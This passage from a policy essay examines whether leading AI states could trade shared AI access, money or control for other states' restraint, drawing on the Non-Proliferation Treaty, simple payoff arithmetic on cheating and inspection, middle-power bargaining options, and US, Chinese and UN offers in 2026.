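Proposals tend to be much vaguer about what happens if the leader breaks its promise. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) commits its members only to "collaborate in good-faith" on spreading the benefits of AI. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that parties could put something valuable in escrow and lose it if they defect. For example, the leader might deposit a slightly older model with a neutral country, which would release it to the recipients if the leader cut off the service without cause. The neutral country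 would have to protect the model from theft.

### What the nuclear treaty delivered

The main precedent is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. The nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

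The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is more precise about what states without nuclear weapons must do than about what they are promised in return. They must bring an inspection agreement into force within 18 months of starting to negotiate it, but the treaty sets no amount of peaceful nuclear assistance and no date for disarmament. It also promises low-cost access to peaceful nuclear explosions for projects such as excavation, but these explosions turned out to have almost no use. An AI treaty that promised access to a particular model could become outdated even faster.

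By the standards of arms control, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been a success. It has 191 parties, and the world has far fewer nuclear-armed states than analysts feared in the 1960s, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, treats even one such failure as unacceptable for AI. If a single superintelligent system would be as dangerous as its drafters believe, an AI treaty that worked only as well as the NPT would fail.

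It is also hard to tell how much of the restraint came from the promise of technology, because many members had a superpower's protection and others did not want a bomb.

Researchers disagree about whether peaceful nuclear help made weapons more likely. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that states receiving such help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually get them, even if the help was only a research reactor or training for scientists. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that states with nuclear energy programs were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. Miller accepts that an energy program makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that the program also draws the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and gives the state more to lose from sanctions.

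Both findings could be right, because Fuhrmann studied cooperation agreements and Miller studied programs to generate electricity. A state that secretly wants a bomb may also seek more agreements, so the aid may not have caused the weapons program. Miller's argument suggests that sharing AI is safest when the supplier can see what the recipient is doing and can withdraw something valuable.

The treaty's biggest failure has been on disarmament. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the conference's draft. It was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement. The immediate obstacle was a dispute over Iran. The United States wanted a statement that Iran could never have nuclear weapons, while Iran wanted the conference to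 condemn American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards.

The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, so the attacks do not show that an honest member would also be attacked. A government considering an AI treaty might still notice that telling inspectors where its facilities are also reveals them to possible attackers. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states that others would not keep their side of the bargain indefinitely if those states neglected theirs.

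*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarizes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no comparable shared view of what makes AI dangerous.

### How software differs from reactors and fuel

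A supplier can punish a customer by stopping deliveries of nuclear fuel, but the customer keeps the reactor and may be able to run it for months on the fuel it has. Hosted AI models are easier to withdraw than reactors, but downloaded models are much harder to withdraw because a copy needs no further deliveries.

Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a storeroom, but they can't count the copies of an AI model. They have a better chance with chips and data centers, which are large and few. But the same hardware can train a permitted model or a forbidden one, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes, so finding a data center does not establish what it is for.

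Peaceful and military uses are also easier to separate under the NPT than they are with AI. Most power reactors use uranium that is not enriched enough for a bomb, so a state seeking one has to take further steps that inspectors may notice. The same AI capability often serves both purposes, as in computer security.

Limits on AI also go out of date, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. An agreement would have to tighten its limit on training computation regularly, which means asking recipients for new concessions. It also needs a condition for ending, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the condition that best tracks whether AI has become safe may be hard to verify or have no precedent in treaties.

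### Sharing money, services, weights or control

States behind the frontier might differ widely in what they want from the leaders. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the proceeds of AI, access to AI systems, and the resources needed to build them. If an exchange depends on restraint, it also matters whether the leader can take back what it gives.

| What the leader shares | What the recipient gets | Can the leader take it back? | Main difficulty |
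|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Funds for any purpose, including engineers | Only future payments | Leaders may not pay |
| Services | Use of a hosted model or finished security work | Yes, quickly | The recipient becomes dependent |
| Model weights | A copy to run and modify | No | Dangerous abilities can spread |
| Control | A vote on what developers build and release | Only by breaking the agreement | Leaders have to give up power |

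Money is the most flexible benefit to share. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit early to donating part of any profits that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce. Companies can make this promise more easily before they are rich, but keeping it becomes harder afterward. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned the excess to a nonprofit, then planned to drop the cap to attract investment. Governments have a poor record too. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, according to Dennis and colleagues.

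Shared services are better suited to trading access for cooperation, because a state loses them if it cheats. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests an international "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries the market serves badly. Such a body could sign one long-term contract on behalf of many countries, which would make it harder for an AI leader to cut one of them off over an unrelated dispute. But services do little for people without the means to use them, and about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access.

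Releasing weights gives recipients the most independence and so leaves the leader with the least influence over what they do next. It also raises the strongest objection to sharing, that dangerous abilities will reach people who misuse them. This objection is much weaker against sharing money or a list of flaws in a country's payment software.

Sharing control would do the most to win cooperation from excluded states. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint international project to develop advanced AI, open to all nations and with a mechanism for dividing the benefits. States that would otherwise have no say could influence what the project builds. Its internal research would be open only to people with the necessary expertise and security checks, so not every member would see it. The leading companies and their governments would have to hand over their most valuable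 asset, and nothing suggests that they are willing.

Sharing technology can also make competition worse. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing narrows the gap between leader and laggard, so a laggard who would have stayed out of a race now thinks it can win. Sharing finished services instead of training methods reduces this risk.

### How much restraint a revocable promise buys

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state values shared access at 10 a year and its own AI program at 7. If it dismantles the program and joins the agreement, it gains 3 a year while the service lasts. If the leader then withdraws permanently and the state needs three years to rebuild, it loses 3 × 7 = 21. When the chance of withdrawal is *q* each year, the service lasts 1/*q* years on average, so joining is worthwhile only if

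3/*q* > 21.

The yearly risk of withdrawal therefore has to be below one in seven, or about 14%. If the state pauses its program and could restart it within a year, it loses only 7 from withdrawal and can accept a yearly risk of up to about 43%.

This supports the recommendation in *Sharing the AI Windfall* to begin with small, reversible steps, such as letting China halt part of its program without dismantling it. But a program that can restart quickly is also easier to continue in secret.

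The United States cut off foreign users in June 2026, so a cautious ministry won't assume the risk is negligible. But access to the public model returned after 19 days, and an interruption that short would harm a state much less than the permanent withdrawal in the example.

Losing the service may also be too mild a punishment for cheating. In the example, a state that secretly keeps its program gets 17 a year until inspectors catch it. After that it gets 7, as it would have without any agreement. Over ten years an honest member earns 100, while a cheater caught after *t* years earns

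17*t* + 7 × (10 − *t*) = 70 + 10*t*.

A state gains by cheating if inspectors take more than three years to discover it. An agreement with slower inspectors would need extra penalties, such as trade sanctions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a scheme in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

The more a state depends on the service, the more it loses by cheating, but dependence also lets the leader demand unrelated concessions. A leader could restrict technology that the market would have spread anyway, then offer to relax the restriction in exchange for concessions. Dennis and colleagues regard this kind of coercion as one of the main dangers of benefit-sharing. An agreement could limit it by listing the only grounds for suspension and letting an outside panel decide whether they apply. The commitment problem would remain,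 because the leader could ignore these rules once it became strong enough.

A leader also harms itself if it makes all help conditional, including security tools, because break-ins in a noncompliant country can spread to others. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States shares satellite position data even with China, because a collision in orbit endangers everyone. Repairs to common software should be shared with rivals for the same reason. Advanced models for research or industry are better bargaining chips, since withholding them does less damage to others.

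### Options for states outside the lead

The terms excluded states can get depend on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes four scenarios based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium," the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. The scenarios are Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

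In the Chokepoint World scenario, progress is fast and the premium is large. A few developers build systems that others can't copy, and the United States keeps its lead in chips and restricts the best models. A middle power's best option may then be to control something in the AI supply chain that the United States needs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think such leverage is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the dangerous ones.

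An offer of access wins little restraint from excluded states when the premium is small, because they can buy or download nearly everything they need and their main task is to put it to use. When the premium is large, access is worth a lot to them, but leaders are least willing to share it. A deal therefore seems most feasible when the premium is moderate. In late 2026 the premium is fairly small for general work and larger for computer security, which makes security the more promising subject for a deal.

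Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes two options for middle powers. One is to align with a superpower by offering its companies public data, energy or preferential treatment. This can bring real benefits but doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The other, which Chatham House prefers, is to coordinate. Middle powers would share threat information through an existing network that includes the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan, prepare joint response teams, and bargain with AI companies as a bloc. The bloc would have some leverage because the companies want trusting customers and a stable digital economy. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private channels for emergencies.

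The strength of a bloc depends on what its members can withhold.

| Source of bargaining power | Who has it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking machines | Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Most of them rely on American protection |
| Minerals | Mining countries, and China for refining | Buyers can stockpile or develop other sources |
| Data and energy | Many countries | Developers can often go elsewhere, and data lose their bargaining value once copied |
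| Markets | The EU, India and other large economies | Shutting out a supplier also hurts local users |
| Votes | Every state | They matter only when a leader wants international support |

The strongest case for offering access in return for cooperation involves chips, because American export controls on China depend on the countries that make chips and the machines to produce them. Forethought argues that democratic middle powers should use America's need for help against China to secure continued access to frontier AI, but concedes that it is hard to make that access dependable. A threat to stop supplying machines would hurt the supplier if carried out, and could endanger the alliance that protects it.

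Countries that can offer only votes or small markets would gain the most from joint action, but those with chip industries have the least need to join because they can negotiate alone. A superpower can also break up a bloc by offering one member a private deal. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that middle powers can preserve meaningful choices by acting together, even though none can match the leaders alone. The bloc's most realistic aims are probably concessions that leaders could easily grant, such as notice before a cutoff and an exemption for emergency services.

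### What leaders have offered by late 2026

Most current offers exchange AI for money, loyalty or supplies, and the American ones are largely commercial. Ratna's *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy* reports that companies announced over $250 billion in deals at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and that Microsoft has committed to investing about $50 billion in AI infrastructure across developing countries by 2030. The US government is combining export promotion with loans from several agencies and with the Pax Silica supply-chain effort. According to Axios, the administration judges allies by how much they can help the United States win the AI race, a test that does not include helping to keep AI safe.

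These investments could still help the countries that receive them. But data centers and loans don't guarantee access to the strongest models, and earlier public funding was small. Dennis and colleagues report that the US Export-Import Bank authorized less than $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help countries buy American AI. A separate American partnership, announced in 2024, pledged $100 million for training and access in developing countries.

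China offers open-weight models and membership in its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts this body with Western-led groups that expect members to share certain values. China's organization requires only that members be sovereign states, and it promises to widen access to AI. This should appeal to many governments, but a body with such loose conditions would struggle to demand restraint. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) reports that India and the Gulf states are expanding their own offers. A developing country that dislikes one supplier's terms therefore now has more alternatives.

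The United Nations has mainly offered a place to talk. Its members agreed to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with a meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Dennis and colleagues had suggested the Dialogue as a forum for working out benefit-sharing. The UN can also help train officials, but it has no frontier model or large supply of chips to distribute. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) describes the New Delhi summit as a chance for developing countries to cooperate directly and rely less on what the leaders in AI choose to give.

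Trading access for restraint would be hardest to arrange between the United States and China, whose restraint matters most. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments said they would reopen official talks on AI safety, paused since 2024. In September Washington announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. The columnist Gideon Rachman judged in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that they had agreed on nothing significant. A working incident channel would at least let each government test, with little at stake, whether the other keeps its promises before either has to rely on a larger commitment.
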